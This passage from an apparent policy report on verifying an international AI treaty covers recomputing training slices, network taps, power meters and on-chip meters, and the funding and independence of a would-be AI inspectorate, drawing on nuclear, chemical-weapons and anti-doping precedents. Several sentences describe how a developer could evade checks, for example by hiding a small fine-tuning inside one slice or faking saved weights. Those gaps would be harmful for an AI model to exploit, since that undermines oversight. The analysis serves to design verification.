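If the developer falsified 1% of the slices, the inspectors have a 95% chance of drawing at least one falsified slice. They repeat 3% of the run, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips about 104 days. The saved weights alone fill 20 petabytes, and the other data needed to resume training would take up several times as much. Storing all this data is expensive but manageable for a company that can afford 30,000 chips.

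The inspectors and the developer both have to trust the cluster. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspectors supply and operate the computers, and the developer controls the room and everything that leaves it. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the initiative's report proposes a mutually verified data centre for the same purpose, linked with simple verification hardware at the inspected sites.

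When inspectors repeat part of the training, the resulting weights will rarely match the saved ones exactly. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can change the total, and thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors must therefore tolerate small differences, and a developer could try to hide changes within that tolerance. Researchers have also found ways to fake saved weights that pass a simple comparison even though the training never happened, so inspectors need additional tests.

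Repeating slices works well against a developer that invents a large part of its training history, but its main weakness is that it can easily miss a small, deliberate addition. Fine-tuning the trillion-weight model on 10 million text fragments takes about 1/200 as much computing as a single slice. If a developer slipped this fine-tuning into one slice, the inspectors would have only a 3% chance of drawing that slice. If the developer instead fine-tuned the model after the recorded run, inspectors could detect the change by comparing the final fingerprint with that of the model in use.

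*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using devices on the network to capture the evidence, so the developer doesn't choose what to record. Its fallback is zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a calculation is correct without revealing the inputs. This would remove the need for a trusted cluster, but it is still far too slow for a frontier training run.

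### Devices that watch the chips

A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and analysts on the trusted cluster check whether it fits the declared work. Power meters and other sensors show how hard the chips are working. If the chips draw more power than the declared job needs, or the job runs suspiciously slowly, they may be running something else. Inspectors could use these methods to check, for example, that a data centre only serves customers and trains no models.

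These estimates are imprecise. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% error leaves 5,000 unaccounted for, more than enough to train the small distilled model described earlier. Greater precision might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. The best taps would also need changes to the hardware next to the chips, and inspectors can't read encrypted traffic without the key.

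The operator also has reason to distrust a tap, which can steal data or sabotage the cluster. After UNSCOM, any government would take the risk of espionage seriously. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, openly published designs that both sides have vetted, scanning the installed devices and dismantling a random sample. These are much the same precautions as those for the warhead detector.

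Amodo, an engineering firm, describes two early projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed in which a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the monitoring, and publishes the results, including failures. The second project is more valuable for an inspectorate because a method that works with a cooperative operator may fail against a hostile one.

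A meter built into the chip would be harder to evade. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak protection against cheating because engineers designed them for finding faults and software can access them. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, which would take another four years to spread widely enough. Inspectors therefore could not count on finding such meters in most data centres until 2032 at the earliest.

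### Six layers and how they fail together

Baker and colleagues combine the technical methods with human sources in a scheme of six layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- power meters and similar sensors, with repeated training to check the declared work
- whistle-blower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer, once fully developed, is meant to be enough by itself to verify an agreement on large-scale AI. It must show that declared work was as described, that the models passed the required tests, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no large data centres are hidden. Inspectors could use secure rooms for the tests and the interviews, but these rooms are not a separate layer.

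The value of six layers depends on how independent they are. If each had an even chance of missing a violation and they failed independently, the chance of all six missing it would be one in 64. But a loyal or frightened workforce weakens whistle-blowing, interviews and intelligence at the same time, and the three technical layers can all fail if the chips came from a factory that nobody tracked. If each group of three behaves like a single layer, the chance of missing the violation rises to one in four.

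The human layers could be ready first. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends, based on the nuclear precedents, setting up an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly when governments become willing. For AI, that could mean starting with secure rooms, interviews and a small trusted cluster, and requiring data centre operators to leave space and connections for monitoring devices that inspectors have yet to approve.

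## Money, staff and independence

An inspectorate is independent if it can report a finding that a powerful member or company dislikes and still have its budget, its inspectors and its head a year later. The main ways to try to prevent such findings are to withhold money, reject particular inspectors, remove the head, or influence serving inspectors with the prospect of later jobs.

### Who pays for the existing bodies

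Member states fund most inspectorates through assessed contributions, compulsory dues set by an agreed scale. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) lists €172.4 million for safeguards, the part of the agency that inspects, out of a proposed 2026 budget of €439.0 million. The OPCW (2025) approved €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives $139.3 million for the test-ban organisation. The figures below for the other three bodies are approximate.

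| Body | Annual budget | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | €172.4 million (2026, proposed) | Member states |
| OPCW | €82.9 million (2026) | Member states |
| CTBTO | $139.3 million (2026) | States that have signed the treaty |
| FATF | €10–15 million | Member governments, which also lend it assessors |
| WADA | $57 million (2025) | Governments and the Olympic movement, half each |
| ECB bank supervision | €680 million (2024) | Banks, through fees |

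The United States is the largest payer at the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO. Its basic rate at the IAEA is 25%, and it pays slightly more for safeguards because it is one of 32 members that make up for discounts given to others. It and China together account for 45% of the agency's budget, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026). The European Central Bank bills each bank by a formula based on its size and risk, and the large banks it supervises directly pay about 95% of the fees.

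Governments also make voluntary contributions for work they particularly want done. Carlson and Tilemann describe how Western governments held down the IAEA's regular budget for decades and paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. They warn that this can give donors disproportionate influence over priorities. In its 2025 budget, the IAEA listed €160.8 million of operational work that had no regular funding.

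A donor can also stop making voluntary contributions without breaking any rule. The OPCW's members decided to fund its work in Syria mainly through such contributions, and set aside only €438,498 of leftover money for it in 2026. That October, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### Arrears and cuts in 2025 and 2026

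All three treaty bodies have been short of money. At the IAEA, unpaid regular dues reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, a level the EU called unprecedented. In June 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. The agency has saved money on staff benefits, among other things, while the amount of nuclear material and the number of plants under safeguards keep growing.

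The OPCW planned 210 inspections of chemical plants in 2026, 13% fewer than the 241 a year its secretariat had carried out until recently (India, 2025). On 23 November 2026 the new director general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the annual budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid its dues in full. Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, that she had written to staff that operations would pause in December. The pause could halt the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

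The OPCW keeps a reserve for late payments, with a target of €8–9 million. That covers five or six weeks of spending, but the missing quarter comes to about €21 million.

CTBTO members had paid about 84% of their 2025 dues by the end of that year, down from about 95% at the same point in 2024. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists the United States among 20 states that had paid only part. *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 95 states that had paid that year's dues in full by 23 August and 27, including China and Russia, that had paid in part. The United States was on neither list. It often pays late in the year, so the August list may make its position look worse than it was. Still, the EU has asked the secretariat to share contingency plans in case dues remain unpaid.

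A budget can also lose purchasing power even when every member pays. The CTBTO's 2026 budget is the same in dollars as its 2025 budget, a policy called zero nominal growth. The United States asked for the same policy at the OPCW in its *Statement at the One Hundred and Tenth Session of the Executive Council*. If prices rise by 3% a year, an inspectorate with a frozen budget can buy 26% less after ten years.

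The penalty for not paying dues is weak. IAEA members lose their vote only when they are more than two years in arrears. A state that pays a quarter of the budget can therefore owe almost half the agency's annual budget indefinitely and still vote. Even losing the vote may not matter much to a large contributor. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States had lost its vote at the CTBTO over $38 million in unpaid dues, and that officials there feared other countries would do the same.

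The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that American money for the CTBTO's network should depend on clear goals and measures. It also complains that the United States pays to run its own monitoring stations and then subsidises everyone else's. Both are reasonable points to negotiate when members set the budget. There is also little sign that the recent American arrears are punishment for particular findings, since the government has fallen behind at many international bodies at once. But late payments can prevent inspections whatever the reason for them.

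### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director general in 1997. Members re-elected him unanimously in 2000, a year early. By early 2002 the American government wanted him to go, accusing him of mismanagement and of acting without consulting members. Bustani said the real reason was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war.

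The OPCW was already short of cash, and the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, threatened to withhold its dues if Bustani stayed. A motion against him failed in the council in March, but in April a special conference of all the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Slightly fewer than half of the states taking part voted to remove him. The following year the tribunal that hears OPCW staff disputes ruled the dismissal unlawful, and Bustani received compensation but was not reinstated.

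Lack of money forced the OPCW to drop many visits to chemical plants in 2001 and 2002, but the number rose again under Bustani's successor once members paid. It is harder to judge whether later heads became more cautious. From 2020 onwards, OPCW investigators blamed Syria's air force for several chemical attacks, despite furious Russian objections, and Fernando Arias, then director general, served out his term. But Russia pays a small share of the budget, so his staying in office is only weak evidence that a head could defy the largest contributor.

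An AI inspectorate could protect its head by having a tribunal rule on alleged misconduct before any vote on dismissal, rather than a year afterwards. It could also limit the head to a single term. Dallafior's term is four years, according to China Daily, and a head who wants a second one needs the votes of governments whose sites the staff inspect. The chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board serves a single five-year term, which removes the temptation to seek favour for reappointment. For AI, a single term of seven or eight years would be better still, because the head would outlast most of the governments that might want revenge.

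### American dues to the World Anti-Doping Agency

Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug in 2021. The Chinese anti-doping agency blamed a contaminated hotel kitchen, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accepted the explanation and did not appeal. When journalists revealed this in 2024, American officials demanded an independent audit of WADA's operations. They then withheld the country's 2024 dues of about $3.6 million and did not pay for 2025 either.

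WADA kept working. The missing sum was about 6% of its annual budget, and the Olympic movement supplies half of its income. Under WADA's rules, the American government also lost eligibility for seats on the governing bodies, and with it some influence over the reforms it wanted. WADA had commissioned a review by a retired Swiss prosecutor, who found no bias towards China, but critics objected that WADA had chosen him.

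This form of pressure is hard to judge because the Americans used it to demand more scrutiny. A government that suspects an inspectorate of being lenient with a rival has few other ways to make it open its files. An AI inspectorate should give members a formal way to demand scrutiny, such as an outside review that a third of the board can order, with reviewers not chosen by the secretariat.

### Iran's rejection of experienced inspectors

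Iran's safeguards agreement lets it refuse inspectors the IAEA proposes and withdraw approval from those it has accepted. In September 2023, during its wider dispute with the agency and Western governments, it withdrew approval from several at once. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said they made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, including specialists in uranium enrichment.

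The agency sent others and kept reporting Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium, so it did not soften its findings. But inspectors also have to notice small changes. In January 2023 inspectors at the Fordow plant had found that the operators had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. Someone who has seen the same pipework many times is more likely to spot such a change. Grossi said the loss seriously affected the agency's work, which is plausible, though nobody can count what the replacements missed.

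The OPCW's rules are somewhat tighter. A state has 30 days to reject names on the list of inspectors, and once it has notice of an inspection it can't remove a member of the team. An AI treaty should copy these rules and also limit the number of rejections. A limit of 10% on a list of 200 would still let a state reject 20 people, perhaps including everyone who can read a model's internal activity. The limit therefore has to apply within each specialism.

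### What 200 AI inspectors would cost

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers earn $500,000–3 million. An AI inspectorate with 200 inspectors would spend $24 million a year on their pay at $120,000 each. At $750,000 each, it would spend $150 million, more than the whole CTBTO budget.

Inspectors' pay is only part of the cost. The OPCW spends €33.2 million on verification and has about 100 inspectors, which comes to about $365,000 per inspector at $1.10 to the euro. If each inspector earns about $120,000, the other $245,000 covers travel, laboratories, analysts and other expenses. At the same rate, 200 AI inspectors would cost $49 million on top of their pay.

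| Staffing of 200 inspectors | Pay | Pay and other costs |
|---|---|---|
| All at $120,000 | $24 million | $73 million |
| 40 at $750,000, 160 at $150,000 | $54 million | $103 million |
| All at $750,000 | $150 million | $199 million |

The cheapest version would cost less than the OPCW, whose budget is about $91 million, and the most expensive would cost slightly more than IAEA safeguards, which cost about $190 million. The allowance for other costs is probably too low, because it is based on the OPCW, which doesn't need its own computing. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips at $30,000 each would add $30 million, excluding electricity.

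National AI institutes are mostly much smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year, Canada's institute C$50 million over five years, and the American institute an appropriation of up to $10 million for 2024. Together, these budgets come to roughly $100 million a year, about the cost of the mixed staff in the table.

The British institute's experience suggests that an inspectorate would not have to match the developers' pay. It has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 and has still hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some engineers will accept a large pay cut for work they think important, especially if they have already made money from shares. People from auditing, policing or the nuclear agencies can do much of the work, such as counting chips, reconciling logs and interviewing staff. But if an inspectorate paid nobody more than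 $130,000, its model testers would probably be people the developers had not wanted to hire, or recent graduates about to leave for a developer.

Paying 40 people $750,000 each would be contentious, because no UN agency pays its head that much. Governments already quarrel over staff benefits in Vienna and would not readily agree to such salaries. A separate treaty body outside the UN pay system would have more freedom to set salaries, as the big development banks do.

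### The seven-year limit and the next job

The OPCW limits most of its professional staff to seven years. The rule prevents people from staying for life and lets member states share the posts among more nationalities. It also forces experienced people to leave, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite this brain drain as a lesson for AI. Even if everyone stays for the full seven years, one in seven leaves each year, and average experience is only three and a half years. Member states have had to allow exceptions for inspectors needed for the destruction of chemical weapons.

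Under the rule, an inspectorate with 200 AI inspectors would have to replace about 29 a year. Some turnover would be useful, because a person who left a developer five years ago may not know how its current models work. But a limit that forces everyone out also makes inspectors think about their next employer. Nuclear inspectors may move to a ministry or a university, while the obvious employers for AI inspectors are the dozen companies they inspect. An inspector nearing the limit could be reluctant to write a harsh report on one of those companies, even if nobody has mentioned a job.

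A cooling-off period reduces this risk. American law, for example, bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. An AI inspectorate's ban would need to cover all frontier developers, since an inspected company's rivals would value what the inspector had learned there. A year without work would put off good applicants unless the inspectorate paid them for it. If half of the 29 leavers wanted to join developers, paying them the mixed staff's average of $270,000 would cost about $4 million a year, a small sum compared with the damage from a compromised finding.

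Recruits who hold shares in a former employer have a conflict of interest. If the company is private, they may be unable to sell their shares, in which case they should not inspect it or its direct competitors.

### Borrowed staff

Governments could lend specialists from their AI institutes, which would be quick and would avoid an argument about salaries. But the specialists' careers would depend on the government that sent them. After UNSCOM, Chinese officials would suspect an American on loan of spying in a Chinese laboratory and of leniency in an American one. Loans from third countries would be easier to accept, but few of those countries have many specialists to lend.

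The European Central Bank partly addresses the risk of divided loyalty among borrowed staff by supervising banks with teams that combine its own staff with those of national supervisors. The team leader usually comes from a different country than the bank being supervised. Colleagues from several countries can notice if one of them is shielding a company. Mixed teams guard against favouritism better than against espionage, because a spy only needs access to the information. An AI inspectorate could use borrowed staff to design tests and analyse logs, and reserve work with model weights and training methods for its own employees.

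### A levy, and whether fees buy influence

A levy on the industry would make the inspectorate less dependent on two governments. It would be easiest to collect on chip sales, because there are few sellers. Nvidia sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in the financial year ending in January 2025, so a 0.1% charge would have raised about $115 million, enough to fund the mixed staff. Developers could instead pay a percentage of their revenue. A charge on declared compute would be the worst of the three options, because developers could pay less by leaving training runs out of their declarations.

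Some international bodies already bill companies directly. The funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers collect money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. But those funds don't inspect their contributors, and governments still have to report who received the oil. The United States or China could stop its companies from paying a similar levy on AI, but it would have to do so openly, by changing a law or giving an order, whereas today it can hold back money from an international body just by paying its dues late.

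The usual objection is that whoever pays the inspectors influences them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modeled on FINRA, which the securities industry funds to oversee its own brokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares such funding to the fees that bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 crisis. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, but some still worry that the public governors' own interests can shift over time.

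The comparison is fair where the payer can choose the inspector. The American Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from savings banks, which could change regulator by changing their type of licence. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual supplied 12–15% of the office's income, and the office was slow to act against the bank's reckless lending before the bank failed in 2008. Congress abolished the office soon afterwards. Banks in the euro area also pay their supervisor, but they can't move to another one or negotiate the fee, and the European Central Bank's investigations of their risk models still led to them having to hold much more capital.

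An AI levy would therefore need a fixed formula and a rule that companies cannot choose their inspectors. Dependence on one company is a harder problem, because with a dozen developers the largest might pay a third of the total. The treaty could cap any company's share at, say, 15%. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the safety standards. An international body could similarly use state dues to fund its board, its standards and its head's office, and the levy to fund computers and inspections.

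The inspectorate would also need a reserve, because payments from either source could stop. If one payer supplies a quarter of a $103 million annual budget and stops paying for two years, the gap is about $52 million. Members could fill a fund of that size before inspections begin and let the secretariat draw on it without a vote. Developers would be the easiest source for the initial payment, since a single contribution made before the first inspection leaves them nothing to withdraw if they dislike a report.

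## Findings of violation and what follows from them

Inspectors with enough money and independence can report a violation, but they rarely decide what happens next. Getting from a discovery to a penalty takes four steps. First, inspectors state the facts, such as that a swab contained enriched uranium. Second, a political body declares that those facts break a rule. Third, someone names the culprit, and fourth, someone imposes the penalty.

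After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, the OPCW's laboratories confirmed the chemical that British scientists had identified, but the OPCW did not say who was responsible. The British government named Russia, and more than 20 countries then expelled over 100 Russian diplomats without any OPCW vote on whether Russia had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Body | States the facts | Declares a violation | Names the culprit | Imposes a cost |
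|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors, through the director general | Governing board | Rarely an issue, since the state answers for its material | Security Council, or governments on their own |
| OPCW | Inspectors and fact-finding missions | Council, or all members together | Its own attribution team, since 2019 | Members can suspend rights; the UN or governments do the rest |
| FATF | Assessors | All FATF members, by consensus | The assessed government | Banks, investors and governments |
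| Aviation safety | ICAO's auditors | ICAO | The national aviation authority | The United States, the EU and other destinations |
| Anti-doping | WADA's investigators | WADA, or a court if the accused objects | WADA for organisations; separate cases for athletes | Sports federations and event organisers |

### Iran, 2002 to 2015

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. By November 2003 IAEA inspectors had reported that Iran had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The IAEA's governing board did not declare a violation then, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment. Iran restarted part of the programme in August 2005. The following month the board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance on the basis of the 2003 report (IAEA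 2005).

The board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006. According to NIAC (2026), an Iranian-American advocacy group that favours diplomacy, the Council demanded in July that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed the first sanctions in December, 37 months after the inspectors' report. More sanctions followed in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Iran was running a single group of 164 centrifuges in April 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by 2013.

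The sanctions hurt Iran's economy, which hardly grew outside the oil sector between 2012 and 2015, according to a World Bank finding cited by NIAC. But NIAC attributes much of Iran's isolation to separate American measures, which cut it off from trade and banking in many other countries. The economic damage probably helped bring Iran to a deal in 2015, though it had not stopped Iran from building centrifuges before then.

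Under the 2015 agreement, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg, and accepted much wider inspections. In return, the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western negotiators feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring them back, so they added a procedure known as snapback:

1. A party to the deal notifies the Security Council that Iran has seriously broken its commitments.
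2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return.

Under snapback, a permanent member can veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions.

### The return of sanctions

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions while the IAEA was still confirming that Iran kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. It started enriching uranium to 60% that April.

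Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions on Iran returned a month later. Russia and China could not prevent this, but they deny that it was legally valid. In September 2026 they vetoed a new mandate for the panel of experts that was to monitor the sanctions, although 11 of the 15 Council members voted for it. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports Russia's argument that the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025 and that the Council no longer had an Iranian nuclear question before it. China's delegate blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

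Snapback therefore worked as its drafters intended, but its effect depends on whether governments apply the sanctions. The automatic rule also covered only the sanctions, so the panel that would have reported who was evading them still needed an ordinary vote.

### The attacks of June 2025 and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. This is weaker than a finding that Iran had diverted some.

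The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

Access recovered a little before it collapsed again. On 9 September 2025 the IAEA's Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the sites the bombing had missed. On 20 November the board asked for a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement. The cancellation may have hindered inspectors less than it seems. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites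 an agency report from earlier that month that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

In February 2026 the IAEA saw on satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It asked to inspect them, and Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a second war. Since then, inspectors have entered only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, in June and September.

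The IAEA's inspectors most need to find 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. The agency had verified 432.9 kg before the attacks and estimated the rest. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is between ten and eleven bombs' worth by the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but by late November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months.

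Iran mainly argues that inspections are unsafe and that information about its sites could help attackers. In November it told the agency that talks could not proceed under American threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The fear has some basis after two wars. But Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr site in June 2026, after reporting attacks there in March and April, while it kept them out of undamaged sites elsewhere.

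Iranian officials have also treated inspectors' access as something to bargain over. After the United States and Iran signed an interim accord in June 2026, IAEA chief Grossi said it required inspections, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit inspectors (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). In September Iran's president said his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

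### Fifteen months between a finding and a referral

The IAEA's statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but put off the report at that meeting and at four later ones to give Iran time to change course. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western governments that wrote the eventual referral recount these delays and conclude that waiting had brought no improvement.

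The referral passed on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. One member could not vote because it was behind with its dues, diplomats told the Associated Press (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The Security Council met on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. An Iranian spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, had reasonably asked why Western governments needed another referral if they thought the old sanctions were back in force.

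Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that by mid-November the agency still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Grossi suggested that inspectors return gradually, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At the board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). They added that Grossi saw no technical reason why inspectors could not enter the bombed sites.

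The IAEA has done the first step well throughout, and even now it states precisely what it cannot confirm. The board was slow to take the second step in 2005 and slow to make the referral in 2026. Delay was not always a mistake, since it helped secure a suspension of enrichment between 2003 and 2005, but it achieved nothing in 2025 and 2026. An AI treaty could allow for both cases by giving its board a fixed period, say 30 days, to act on a finding, and letting it extend that period only if the inspected state keeps admitting inspectors.

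Israel attacked Iran one day after the IAEA's board voted to find Iran in non-compliance. Israel had prepared the operation for months, so the vote probably did not cause it. Still, other governments may conclude that a finding of non-compliance exposes a country to bombing. IAEA members had resolved decades earlier that attacks on peaceful nuclear sites violate international law, but the resolution did not protect Iran's sites. Inspectors also knew less about Iran's uranium after the bombing than before it. An AI inspectorate's list of declared data centres, with their chips and power connections, would be as useful to an air force as a list of nuclear sites. Governments might accept that risk more readily if the inspectorate encrypted the list and let only a few staff open it, but this would not hide the largest data centres, which are visible from space.

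### The Russian veto over Syria and the OPCW's answer

In Syria the dispute was over the third step. The OPCW's fact-finding missions could say whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's agreement, set up a joint UN-OPCW team to identify the culprits. Over the next year it blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for an attack with mustard gas.

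On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate of the team investigating it on 24 October, two days before the team reported that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia cast two more vetoes in November, and the team closed. Russian diplomats complained that the investigators had never visited the town, which the team had considered too dangerous. This did weaken the evidence, but it can hardly have been Russia's main reason, because Russia cast its first veto before the report came out.

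No country has a veto at the OPCW. In June 2018 Britain and its allies called a special session of all the members, who voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. The secretariat's attribution team started work in 2019 and has since blamed Syria's air force for several attacks. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

The members made it possible to name the culprit by moving attribution away from the Security Council. They could not also move the power to impose serious penalties, and losing voting rights mattered little to Assad's government. But after the team's findings, Syria and Russia could no longer claim that nobody knew who was responsible.

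Identifying who is responsible for a violation would be harder with AI than with uranium. When AI agents break into a company, the responsible party might be the developer, a customer who gave the agents instructions, someone who stole the model's weights, or a state that hired any of these. It may also be that nobody told the agents to do it. The OPCW had existed for 21 years before its members gave it the authority to attribute chemical attacks. The founders of an AI inspectorate should include this authority in the founding treaty, before any government has a particular ally to protect.

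### FATF's grey list

Governments work hard to stay off the lists kept by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), even though it has no court and cannot fine anyone. A country that does badly in FATF's evaluations may be put on the grey list, which names countries that have serious weaknesses and have promised to fix them. The worst cases go on a blacklist, which contains North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Banks avoid grey-listed countries to some extent without FATF telling them to, because extra checks on customers there cost money and a mistake can bring a fine at home.

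International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold tried to measure the effect in a 2021 working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*. Using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, they compared the foreign capital that came in while a country was on the list with the amount the data predicted if it had not been listed. The prediction has to account for growth, interest rates, political risk and many other factors. They used a machine-learning method to select these factors from a long list of candidates, so that their own preferences could not easily influence the result.

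Listing reduces capital inflows by an estimated 7.6% of GDP, or about $30 billion for a country with a GDP of $400 billion. The estimated declines are 3.0% of GDP for direct investment, 2.9% for purchases of shares and bonds, and 3.6% for other flows, mostly bank loans.

The 7.6% estimate is probably too high. For many developing countries it would be most of the foreign capital they receive in a year. The three parts add up to 9.5%, not 7.6%, because the economists estimated each one separately, and the gap gives some idea of how uncertain the figures are. A government that loses control of its finances may also frighten investors and fail its FATF evaluation at about the same time, and the method can correct for that only if the trouble shows up in the data. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect in an earlier study of bank transfers: listed countries received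 up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. The United Arab Emirates attracted record direct investment in 2022 and 2023, though it was on the grey list for nearly all of that time.

Governments nonetheless behave as if the list matters. By 2025 FATF had publicly listed more than 110 countries, and over 80 of them had left the list after making the reforms it asked for. Pakistan joined the grey list in June 2018. In February 2020, days before FATF was due to review Pakistan's progress, a court in Lahore convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India and the United States blame Saeed for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Pakistan left the list in October 2022 after completing 34 agreed measures. Some of these reforms may have changed little in practice, but Saeed's conviction is hard to explain without outside pressure.

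### Restrictions on airlines

Aviation works similarly, except that countries restrict landing rights rather than bank transfers. When ICAO records a significant safety concern, destination countries decide how to respond. The FAA can put the country in "Category 2", which lets its airlines keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. The EU has kept a list of banned airlines since 2006, which sometimes includes every airline a country has licensed.

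ICAO red-flagged Thailand in June 2015, and the FAA downgraded its safety rating that December. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and made its airlines reapply for their licences. ICAO lifted the flag in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until April 2025. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in July 2007, began to readmit the better ones two years later, and lifted the last of the bans in June 2018.

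Russia's case shows the limits of this pressure. In 2022 Russia let its airlines keep and re-register hundreds of leased foreign aircraft without the owners' consent. The FAA downgraded the country's safety rating, the EU banned 21 Russian airlines, and ICAO issued a red flag. But Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian aircraft over the invasion of Ukraine, so the Russian authorities had little left to lose.

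### The ban on Russia in sport

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) learned in 2016 that recommending a penalty did not ensure that it would be imposed. That July, Richard McLaren, an investigator WADA had appointed, reported that the Russian state had run a scheme to swap and hide athletes' urine samples. WADA urged the International Olympic Committee to exclude the Russian team from the Rio Games. The committee instead left the decision to each sport's federation, and about 270 Russians competed.

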